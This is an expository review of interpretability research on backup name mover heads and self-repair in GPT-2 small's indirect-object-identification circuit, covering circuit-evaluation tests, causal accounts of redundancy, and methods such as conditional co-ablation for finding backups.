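The name movers and the backups are only partly like an OR gate. With a pure OR gate, removing either group alone would cause no loss, but in *Conditional Co-Ablation* it caused a loss of about 0.3 logits. Removing both groups caused a loss of 1.30 logits, a little over half of which appears only when both are missing.

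Ablating one head at a time barely separates the backups from the name movers. Removing one backup from the intact model lowers performance by about 0.05 on average, and removing one name mover lowers it by about 0.10. A cut-off low enough to include the typical name mover would barely exclude the backups.

#### A smaller circuit that is more faithful

The full circuit of 26 heads has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it reaches 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. The simpler circuit has no backup or negative name movers, and its gap is only 0.1.

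So a list half as long is more faithful, probably because its errors cancel. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from the isolated full circuit, the logit difference rose to 4.07, above the model's 3.56. Leaving those heads out makes a circuit overshoot, while leaving out backups and some of the earlier heads should make it fall short. *F* is also an average over sentences, so a circuit that overshoots on some and falls short on others can still have a small gap.

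The same difficulty appears in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the three tests to heads that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin between answers. With another 110 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model, because some of the heads still left out had been reducing the model's performance. The larger circuit could do the task, but it was not a faithful copy of the model.

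By faithfulness alone, then, the backups are unnecessary and may even be a poor addition.

#### Completeness favours the backups, up to a point

Wang and colleagues chose *K* in three ways: at random, by whole class of heads, and by a greedy search for the sets that caused the largest gaps. The simpler circuit failed when *K* was a random set or a whole class. Without its name movers, that circuit has no other heads to copy "Mary", whereas the full model still has the backups.

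The paper reports that the 26-head circuit passed both of these tests with small gaps, but its appendix makes this harder to accept for the name movers. Without these heads, the isolated circuit scored nearly 1.3 below the full model, although the true gap may be smaller because the paper gives conflicting starting values for the circuit.

Gong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing drops in score instead of final scores. They measure how far the score falls when the name movers are removed, first in the full model and then in the circuit, and take the difference between the two drops. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. When they added random heads instead of the backups, it was about 0.50, so the improvement did not come just from adding more heads. The backups make the circuit more complete, but most of the difference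 remains.

The greedy search found much larger gaps in both circuits. It built *K* one head at a time, choosing from a small random sample of the circuit's heads at each step. The gaps reached 3.09 in the full circuit, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and were similarly large in the simpler circuit. Adding the backups therefore keeps the gap small for the obvious removals, but not for the worst ones.

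Wang and colleagues publish four of the sets the search found. All four include at least one induction head and one previous-token head, but only one includes a backup head, 11.2. This suggests that the missing parts are not all name movers, and that some may lie earlier, where the model detects the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found the sets hard to interpret and left them for future work.

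#### Minimality sets a low bar

Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test with a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely met this minimum, and their scores were measured in a circuit that had already lost most of its performance.

The score also ignores the direction of the change. Name mover 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Taken by itself, this result suggests that the circuit performs better without one of its three main heads. With a different *K*, removing 9.6 might lower the logit difference. But its published score of 0.20 is lower than the scores of three backups, including 0.42 for 11.2.

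The test shows that the backups can affect the circuit's output, but not that each one contributes usefully or that a different list would do worse. Several lists could probably pass, since the choice of backups hardly changes the circuit's behaviour.

### The argument that membership is indeterminate

These conflicting results could mean that researchers need better tests. They could also mean that there is no fact to discover. The argument for the second view has three premises:

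1. A head is a member of a circuit if it is causally important to the task.
2. How important a head is depends on which other components are intact.
3. No one condition of the network is privileged as the place to measure importance.

If all three are true, a head that matters in one condition but not in another is neither a member nor a non-member, at least until someone specifies the condition. The exceptions are heads that matter in every reasonable condition, which are members, and heads that never matter, which are not.

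#### Is membership the same as importance?

Defining a circuit's members by what they compute would include a backup head because it copies names, whether or not the model needs it to. But this definition would also include every other head able to copy a name, even any that contribute nothing to the model's output on IOI sentences.

Importance to the final answer can also be too narrow a criterion. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. A previous circuit for continuing numbered lists included a component that predicts the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then searched for whatever affected that component, rather than the final answer, and found components earlier in the model that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The original search had missed these components,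 which help to explain how the model recognises a sequence.

He concludes that researchers should keep some components of this kind, but warns that keeping all of them would make the circuit too large to understand. His conclusion makes the first premise less precise, because a head can be important to the answer or only to another member of the circuit. Both kinds of importance still depend on other components.

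#### Does importance depend on what else is intact?

The OR gate proves that it can. A makes no difference while B is active and a difference of 1 while B is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into a general equation for patching experiments:

*Effect of removing a head from the normal run* = *effect of restoring it alone in the altered run* + *interaction*

In the altered run, every component has the output it would give on a different sentence. For the OR gate, A and B are both off in that run, and restoring A raises the output from 0 to 1. Removing A from the normal run has no effect, so the equation is 0 = 1 + (−1), where −1 is the interaction. This negative interaction hides A's ability to produce the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that negative interactions hide part of the backup name movers' importance in the same way.

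The two measures can rank heads very differently. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.92 when the altered sentence only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names. In a similar test on GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. The interaction disappears if later layers respond linearly to both the head and everything that bypasses it, but this is rarely exactly true of real networks.

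Even the whole circuit's importance depends on the heads outside it. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating the 26 circuit heads alone did. The second premise is therefore well supported.

#### Is the undisturbed model privileged?

The third premise is the weakest. One could reply that the undisturbed model is privileged because people use GPT-2 small with all its heads, not with three missing. If a head matters only in a state that no input would produce, we may learn more from it about the experiment than about the model.

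This reply works well for a specific question, such as how GPT-2 small completes a particular sentence. The explanation should describe what the heads actually contribute, so backup heads belong on the list to the extent that they help before any ablation, regardless of what they would do after one.

Anyone who treats the running model as the standard still has to choose which sentences to run it on, because its heads do different things on different text. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only one narrow task. For example, two heads could duplicate each other on IOI sentences and do separate jobs on other text.

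Requiring the measurement to start from the undisturbed model also isn't enough, because that doesn't settle whether later heads may respond to the change. The name movers' direct and total effects both describe a change to the same intact model and differ only in whether later heads may respond, yet the direct effect is nine times the total effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers the best argument for giving the intact model priority when deciding which heads belong to a circuit. If later components respond to an ablation through fixed couplings that are already active in the intact model, a full account of that model would include those couplings and could predict the effects of many ablations. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses when they disturbed larger models in an unrelated way, and also in versions of those models without instruction training. But this account would need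 more than a list of members, and the measured couplings explain only part of the backup heads' response in GPT-2 small.

The damaged model matters more if the aim is to disable a behaviour, because then it is the one that will run.

The right condition to examine depends on the question, since normal operation is best studied in the undisturbed model and the effects of removal in the model after the removal. The claim that no condition is privileged is therefore too strong. The argument shows only that no single answer about whether a head is in a circuit holds for every question. Membership depends on the purpose, the set of sentences and, for backups, the heads already removed.

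### Backups and pre-empted causes

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about causes. Under the simplest test of causation, the counterfactual or "but-for" test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Ablating a single head applies the same test, which fails when a backup can produce the effect instead.

Mueller uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken it, the outcome is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw pre-empts Billy's. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test fails to identify her throw as a cause.

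Discussions of this problem use diagrams of neurons with backups. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) represents a general, a major and a private as neurons. The general's neuron causes the private's to fire, yet the but-for test misses this because the major's neuron would have made it fire anyway.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, because the primary component prevents the backup from making its full contribution. He says ordinary ablations would find the primary head but not the backup. This is true only when the backup's compensation for the ablated head is partial.

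*The Hydra Effect* likewise asks, about attention layers, whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or one that takes over after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality may help, but they do not apply it.

#### What Halpern's theory implies for two heads

Halpern's theory repairs the but-for test by allowing some other variables, called witnesses, to stay fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses his modified definition, in which witnesses must keep the values they actually had. In outline, a set of factors caused an outcome if:

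- the factors and the outcome both occurred;
- changing the factors, with some chosen witnesses held at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome;
- no smaller part of the set would pass the same test.

Suppose that head A supplies the answer and head B switches on only when A is off. Turning A off leaves the output at 1, because B switches on. But B was actually off, and if we hold it off as a witness, turning A off changes the output to 0. A is therefore a cause, while B is not, because turning it on makes no difference to the output. The theory gives a count of one head, A.

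The result is different when both heads are active from the start. Holding B at its actual value now means keeping it on, so turning off A has no effect, and the same applies to B. Turning off both does prevent the output, so under the modified definition A and B together are the cause and neither is a cause alone. The original definition, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, sometimes lets witnesses take values they did not actually have. Holding B off would then make A a cause, and B would be a cause by the same reasoning.

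This second result matches the account in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), in which an outcome is overdetermined if, under a given theory, it has a cause that fails the but-for test. Whether an outcome is overdetermined therefore depends on the theory, just as the number of heads in an OR gate depends on the rule for counting them.

Path patching likewise holds a backup at its actual value to isolate a direct effect. Halpern's theory therefore gives a reason to use direct effects when asking which head was responsible in the intact model. Under the theory, the answer to McGrath and colleagues would be that the layer that acted was responsible, not the layers that would have compensated.

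#### Why the theory does not settle the IOI circuit

The backup name movers fall between the two simple cases, because they are active before the ablation but contribute more after it. The theory also needs a definite outcome, such as "the logit difference is above 1", and the answer depends on which outcome a researcher picks.

Gong and colleagues' averages show how much this matters. The table subtracts each group's direct contribution from the intact model's logit difference of 2.57, treating the group as a single factor and holding everything else at its actual value:

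| Group removed | Logit difference | Cause of a difference above 1? | Cause of a difference above 2.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 backups | 2.00 | No | Yes |

Only the name movers count with the lower threshold, but the backups count too with the higher one. Mueller argues that circuit researchers who measure effects on a continuous scale still usually apply an arbitrary threshold at the end, which brings back the problems of treating causation as yes-or-no.

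Actual causality also concerns a single event, while a circuit is supposed to explain a whole task. A head could be a cause on one IOI sentence and not on the next, so deciding which heads are members would require another rule for how many sentences a head must be a cause on.

### Whether the backups are only borderline members

Rushing and Nanda's more practical reply to these worries is that finding a circuit requires only a yes or no for each component, not an exact measure of its importance. They also argue that importance is concentrated in a few components. If one head matters a hundred times as much as another, self-repair could hide half of the first head's effect and it would still be counted as part of the circuit, so only borderline heads would be misclassified.

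They acknowledge that repair can be complete or excessive on a narrow set of sentences, and that it can vary enough between components to change which borderline heads are included in the circuit. They also leave open whether a head with a large direct effect, whose loss is completely repaired, is irrelevant or is important but compensated for.

The reply looks good for direct contributions in GPT-2 small, where each name mover supplies an average of 0.84 logits and each backup only 0.07, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Under single ablations, the ratio is only about 2 to 1, because self-repair shrinks the apparent importance of the name movers so much that they too come closer to being borderline cases. The IOI task is also the kind of narrow test that Rushing and Nanda warn about.

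The minimality scores give another way to check. If importance were concentrated in a few heads, a modest change in the cut-off would hardly affect the list. The table below applies higher cut-offs to the scores that Wang and colleagues published:

| Minimum score, as a share of the model's logit difference | Heads left | Name movers left | Backups left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 3 | 8 |
| 5% | 21 | 3 | 3 |
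| 10% | 15 | 1 | 1 |

At 5%, only five heads drop out, all of them backups (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2 and 11.9), and these are the borderline members that Rushing and Nanda's reply predicts. At 10%, the circuit would keep only one name mover, 9.9, and one backup, 11.2. These scores come from one choice of *K* per head, and a more thorough search might raise some of them. Still, the scores decline steadily, with no clear gap between important heads and the rest.

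Most of the eight backup heads are borderline as individuals, but head 11.2 is not. The eight are not borderline as a group either, since together they matter to the intact model as much as the name movers do. A procedure that judges heads one at a time could make a reasonable decision about each backup and still leave out a group that matters.

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components as a minor problem, because a network may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. A search that misses redundant heads would then consistently underestimate the mechanisms behind the more redundant behaviours. Omitting the backups is a small error for someone who wants only the main route by which GPT-2 small produces "Mary", but it removes 8 of the 26 heads from a count of the circuit.

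## Finding backups that single ablations miss

Ablating GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time takes 144 experiments. Ablating every pair takes 10,296, which is still practical for a model this small. But there are three name movers, so testing what the model loses without them and one backup means removing four heads at once. There are about 17 million sets of four heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ (2¹⁴⁴) sets of any size, far too many to test.

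Ablating heads in pairs can also miss backups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives an example of three inputs that together carry information about the outcome, although no single input or pair does. The equivalent for ablation is three heads that act as an OR gate, where removing any one or two of them changes nothing.

Wang and colleagues avoided this search because they already suspected that other heads did the name movers' job and knew which three to remove. Several newer methods try to replace such guesses with a procedure.

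### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a set of primary heads, *S*, which the researcher supplies. It measures the effect of ablating every other head twice, once with *S* in place and once with *S* removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows:

*Growth score of head u* = *E*(effect of ablating *u* with *S* removed) − *E*(effect of ablating *u* with *S* present)

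*E* measures the size of the effect across the whole vocabulary:

*E* = average over prompts of Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

Here *v*ᵢ is the change in token *i*'s logit, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities. *E* is the variance of the logit changes. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a score of zero, as it should, because this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a researcher can apply it without knowing what a backup should write.

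With the three name movers as *S*, GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads. Each needs two ablated runs, and ablating *S* alone takes one more, so the search takes 283 runs in addition to the normal one. Gong and colleagues completed it in about six seconds on one graphics processor. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, took six minutes.

In the two-head OR gate, suppose the researcher supplies A as the primary head, and let *E* be simply the square of the change in the output:

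| Candidate | Effect with A present | Effect with A removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the other side of the OR gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A head that always adds 1 by itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only B gets a positive score. The head that always adds 1 is important, but its importance doesn't depend on A. If the researcher had supplied B instead, A would have scored 1, so the method shows that the two heads can replace each other but not which of them is primary.

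The method also misses both backups if B and a third head, C, can each compensate for the loss of A. Removing A along with either backup leaves the other in place, so both score zero. Adding one of them to *S* and repeating the scan would expose the other, but the first scan gives the researcher no reason to do so.

### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to the usual measurements of the undisturbed model. Their proof uses a backup *b*, an irrelevant head *n* and a primary signal *q*, which is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are removed. Both *b* and *n* have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The model's output is:

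*logits* = *base* + [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*] × *w*

The vector *w* is the answer's contribution to the logits, and *n* doesn't appear in the equation. The part in brackets is an OR gate written as arithmetic. It equals 1 if either *q* or *b* is 1, so changing *b* has no effect while *q* is 1.

| Measurement | Backup *b* | Irrelevant head *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
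| Gradient of the output with respect to the activation | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it after the primary heads | *w* | 0 |

Any score calculated from the first three measurements must be the same for both heads, so single ablation and the standard gradient methods cannot find a perfectly dormant backup.

The proof doesn't cover everything a researcher can observe in the intact model, such as where a head attends or whether its output varies with the name movers' outputs. GPT-2 small's backups also aren't perfectly dormant, so they only partly resemble the extreme case the proof describes.

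A second theorem shows that the change in a head's effect is a sum of interactions. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that smaller groups of the same heads do not account for. In the OR gate, removing both heads has an effect of 1 and removing either alone has an effect of 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. With three name movers, the change in a backup's effect is the sum of seven interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs of them and one with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures this sum without testing each combination, although positive and negative interactions can cancel within it. The larger combinations add little in GPT-2 small, where a version that used only the pairwise interactions ranked the backups almost as well but needed 567 runs.

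### Recovering the eight documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether the growth score ranks the eight backups from 2022 above the other 133 candidates. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a random backup ranks above a random head from the other 133, so guessing gives 0.5. The gradient scores in the table estimate the effect of an ablation without performing it. GradDrop is a correction from *AtP*.

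| Ranking method | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Gradient score with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating one head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient score with GradDrop | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the damaged model with the original. A ranking based only on the damaged model mixes heads that became important after the damage with heads that were already important. Subtracting each head's effect in the original model separates the two groups, and this works about as well with gradients as with real ablations.

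A ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still put many wrong candidates near the top when only 8 of 141 are correct. Average precision depends more on the top of the list, and the growth score achieved 0.557, compared with 0.098 for GradDrop. The growth score ranked four of the eight documented backups in its top eight and about six in its top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20 and raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default because it fits their theorem and avoids dividing by effects close to zero.

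To check that the result depends on removing the name movers specifically, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore grow in response to losing the name movers, not to damage in general.

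The supplied set doesn't have to be complete, since removing only one name mover gave 0.94. Wrong additions do more harm, as adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, but the method does more than pick out late heads, since it scored 0.909 among the heads in those layers.

#### The answer key comes from 2022

The test treats the heads that Wang and colleagues picked with their arbitrary 2% threshold as the correct backups. A method is therefore marked wrong if it finds a real backup that fell below the threshold, and marked right if it finds a listed head that hardly responds to the name movers. For comparison, Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution to the logit difference, which is close to the original 2022 procedure. This ranking scored 0.971, better than their own method,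 probably in part because the labels came from much the same measurement. Its top eight heads also repeatedly included 10.7, the negative name mover that the 2022 rule excluded.

They therefore built a second list without removing any name movers. They selected heads that attend to "Mary" and tend to copy names, then labelled the three with the largest direct contributions as primary and the weak contributors as dormant. The three primary heads were exactly the documented name movers. Of the five dormant heads, three were documented backups and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. On this list, the growth score reached 0.983 and single ablation only 0.444. This makes it less likely that the main result is an artefact of the 2022 labels, although a test with five dormant heads is very small.

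The intact model contains more information about the backups than the 0.665 reflects. In the same experiments, ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the final word to "Mary" gave 0.96 without any ablation. This ranking requires knowing in advance what a name mover attends to, so it is less useful for an unfamiliar task.

#### Completing the circuit

Adding the listed backups to a circuit should also make it respond to damage as the full model does. Incompleteness measures the gap between the two responses. Adding the eight heads with the most growth to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit's 0.30.

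This result is weaker than it looks, because the eight heads with the largest effects after the knockout reduced the gap even further, to 0.18, and only one of them was a documented backup. Evidently, a circuit can match the size of the model's response with the wrong heads.

As a stricter check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads and compared the result with that of removing the documented backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for the growth score and 1.24 for random heads, a modest advantage. The growth score's advantage was clearer across the whole output distribution, where its divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

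### Weaker evidence on other tasks and models

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only one in these tests with documented backups. To test other mechanisms, Gong and colleagues removed a group of heads, then repeated their freezing test on each remaining head to see how much repair it had been providing. They did this for the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, with three kinds of prompt for each group.

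The rank correlation between the growth score and measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201), where 1 is perfect agreement. The mean was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. Most heads probably provide almost no repair, so their order may be largely noise, which would lower the correlation even if the method ranked the few important heads well. Still, the full ranking is not a reliable guide to how much each head repairs.

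The other wide test covered eight models from six families. In each model, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and then another ten chosen by each method, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated text. The growth score's ten heads did more damage than random heads in all eight models. Averaged over families, they did 6.7 times as much, though a ratio of 22 in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised that average considerably. GradDrop, which is computed without running the damaged model, averaged 6.9. Any method that finds important heads can do well on this test, whether or not their importance grew, so the results are only weak evidence that a method finds backups in particular.

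The method's main practical limit is that the researcher must supply *S*, and Gong and colleagues leave finding it to other work. For the name movers, the researcher can use direct effects to find *S*, because these heads write most of the answer in the intact model. Finding *S* is harder for a redundant pair earlier in the network. Neither head has a direct effect on the answer, and ablating either one alone shows nothing, so the researcher has no obvious primary head to start from.

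### Corrupting and restoring: AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues propose a search that doesn't need a primary set. Most circuit searches start from the normal run and replace one component's output at a time with its output on an altered sentence. A search can also start from the run on the altered sentence and restore one component's normal output.

Which direction works depends on how components combine. Besides AND and OR gates, Chen and colleagues define an ADDER gate, where each input makes its own contribution to a sum. They built all three in a tiny transformer with two heads:

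| Gate | Normal output | Fall when one head is corrupted | Rise when one head is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Because corrupting misses OR gates and restoring misses AND gates, Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search on the connections between components. They classify a connection as AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER if both do.

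In the IOI circuit, the connections from the three name movers to the output form an ADDER gate. Several S-inhibition heads feed the backup name movers through OR gates. An induction head needs both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, so their connections to it form an AND gate.

On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, removing a circuit found with both searches damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by corruption alone. The improvement was largest for edge attribution patching, a gradient method that misses both sides of an OR gate. With the other two methods, faithfulness hardly changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit so far is mostly theoretical.

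The number of OR connections also depends on the search method. ACDC returned about equal numbers of all three types, while the other two methods returned far fewer OR connections. The classification also assumes that the corrupting and restoring circuits are the same size. If they aren't, some ADDER connections are mislabeled. These figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains.

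Restoration and conditional co-ablation can miss different backups. If heads B and C can each cover for A, restoring either one reveals that it is a backup, but conditional co-ablation gives both a growth score of zero. Restoration puts back only what a head wrote in the normal run, so it misses a backup that writes nothing until the primary heads fail. Conditional co-ablation works better in that case because it lets the head respond to the ablation.

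### What each direction misses in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in both ways on 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences, using altered sentences with three unrelated names:

| Heads | Rank by restoring | Rank by corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 1 | 12 |
| The four backups that resemble name movers | 4–12 | 15–128 |
| The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 19–139 | 2–26 |

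Restoring head 9.9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the normal run lowers the difference by only 0.29. The interaction of −2.28 accounts for the gap. A researcher who corrupted heads one at a time and kept the top 26 would miss some of the backup heads that contribute most to the answer when restored alone.

Restoration alone would be no better, because it misses eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Only 5.5 ranks in the top 26. These heads send a signal that other heads must act on, but those other heads are still responding to a sentence with no repeated name. The choice of altered sentence also matters. If the altered sentence merely swaps the two names, it still has a repeated name, and corruption misses all four induction heads too.

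Three of the four backups in the table that restoration reveals (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) barely respond to the loss of the name movers. This may help to explain why conditional co-ablation put only half of the documented list in its top eight.

Heads outside the circuit can change from helpful to harmful when the circuit is ablated, so no single importance score for the group could predict its effect in both cases. Ablating these 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 circuit heads were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated.

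Some popular benchmarks for circuit searches hardly test this problem. They use small transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found that in 99 of them there was essentially no interaction between a component and the rest of the model. A search could therefore score well on these benchmarks and still be unable to find a backup head.

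### Correcting the gradients

Large models have too many components to ablate one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects of ablation from gradients. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so the estimate is poor when the model responds differently to a large one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to how later layers respond. It offers a correction based on second derivatives, but the correction alone doesn't make a circuit complete.

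Attention causes some of the errors. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change in its query barely changes the weights, so the gradient can miss the effect of a large change. AtP* corrects for this by calculating the actual change in the attention weights and using gradients only for the steps after that.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a form of self-repair inside a single head. Suppose a sentence mentions Mary twice and a head gives each mention half of its attention. Lowering the attention score of one mention shifts weight to the other, and the head still copies "Mary". The gradient for the score of position *j* shows why both mentions look unimportant:

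*Gradient for j* = *s*ⱼ × Σ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

Here *s* is the attention weight on a position and *g* is how much the output changes with that weight. The two mentions have the same *g*, so their difference is zero, and every other position has a weight close to zero. The whole gradient therefore nearly vanishes, as it does for an OR gate.

The correction spreads the attention weights more evenly while calculating the gradient, so that positions with different information enter the sum. Edin and colleagues also hold the normalisation scale fixed, and they halve gradients where the same input enters a product twice and would otherwise count double. Their method did best on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes the IOI task. It should help find heads that direct attention, but the attention correction deals with compensation between words within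 one head, not compensation by a separate head such as a backup name mover.

Gradients can also measure a component's importance correctly when single ablations don't. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to sort or reverse number sequences, then ranked the components by gradient and by the damage from ablating each one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and it was negative in one of the ten sorting models.

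Ye labelled components "bloats" if their gradients were large but ablating them individually did little harm. In the sorting models, removing one bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The gradients therefore showed their joint importance better than single ablations did. Ye calls the joint loss 14 times what the individual results predict, but this divides it by the average single loss instead of the sum, so part of the ratio would appear even if the components were independent. The single and joint losses also varied widely between models, from 9 and 14 points in one to −0.5 and 73 in another.

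### Looking for heads that act together

Correlations between heads could provide a shortlist of groups to ablate. In GPT-2 small, correlation with the name movers' output identifies the backups well, but only if the primary heads are already known. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) clusters heads without this information.

For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded whether each head's attention was more sharply focused than usual, then clustered heads that tended to focus on the same inputs. Xu then ablated a whole cluster and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of heads of the same size. In OLMo 1B, ablating a cluster of five heads in the first layer raised the prediction loss by 1.85, slightly more than ablating all 16 heads in that layer. Clusters in Pythia 1B also passed the test. Xu didn't use the heads' known functions to form the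 clusters, but did use them to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test, so the procedure wasn't fully automatic.

In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, the method found a cluster of heads that were more strongly related than chance would explain, but ablating the cluster improved the model's predictions. Heads that respond to the same signal can focus on the same inputs without doing anything useful together.

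Ablating a cluster of heads together could reveal a redundant group that single ablations miss, if the cluster contains every head that can perform the task. A cluster of only backups could look unimportant, because the primary heads would still be active.

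## How self-repair raises and lowers coverage figures

The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18.1%. Without the eight backup name movers, it contains 18, or 12.5%. The backups therefore account for almost a third of the circuit's coverage, although researchers know less about them than about most of its other heads.

### The same circuit in different units

The 1.1% that Wang and colleagues report is a share of head-position pairs. It implies sentences of about 16 tokens, since 26 / (144 × 16) is 1.1%. The percentage would halve on sentences twice as long, even if the model used the same heads in the same way.

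If we count parameters instead, the 26 heads hold about 5.1 million of the model's 124 million. Each head has four matrices of 768 × 64 numbers, or about 197,000 parameters.

| Unit | All 26 heads | Without the eight backups |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, out of 144 | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| Heads in the last three layers, out of 36 | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Head-position pairs, in a sentence of about 16 tokens | 1.1% | 0.8% |
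| Parameters, out of 124 million | 4.1% | 2.9% |

All eight backup heads are in the last three layers, so the decision to include them affects coverage most there. Even explaining all 144 heads would leave most of the model unexplained, because together they hold only about 23% of its parameters.

Functions are harder to count. Wang and colleagues sort the 26 heads into seven classes, and the backups add at most one class, or none if they are in fact weak name movers. Turning this into a percentage would require a list of everything the model's heads do. If, for illustration, each of the 144 heads had three roles, there would be 432 roles, and the circuit would explain 26 of them, or 6%.

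The share of behaviour reproduced is much higher, at 87% for the full circuit run alone, and higher still for the simpler 13-head circuit. The MLPs keep running in both tests and contribute to these results. The percentage applies only to one narrow task.

### A 24-head version of the published circuit

Even the list of heads isn't fixed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests its theory of self-repair on what it describes as the published IOI circuit, but its version has 24 heads:

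| Layers | 2022 appendix | *Every Ablation Is a Dose* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 9 heads: 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9, 11.10 | 10 heads: the same nine and 11.6 |
| 9 | 4 heads: 9.0, 9.6, 9.7, 9.9 | The same 4 heads |
| 0 to 8 | 13 heads: 0.1, 0.10, 2.2, 3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 10 heads |
| Total | 26 | 24 |

The three missing heads are probably 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, the "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads. The main text of the 2022 paper describes only two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and the fuzzy ones appear in an appendix. A count based on the main text gives two of each, plus two previous-token heads and four S-inhibition heads, for a total of ten. This is an inference, because Ahmad and colleagues do not name all ten.

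Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup name mover and credit the label to Wang and colleagues, whose list doesn't include it. This may be a mistake, but the head does behave like a backup. It responds more strongly to the name movers' signal than four of the six listed backups that Ahmad and colleagues tested, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* also picked it out using a different method. On this evidence, 11.6 has a better claim to be on the list than some of the heads already there.

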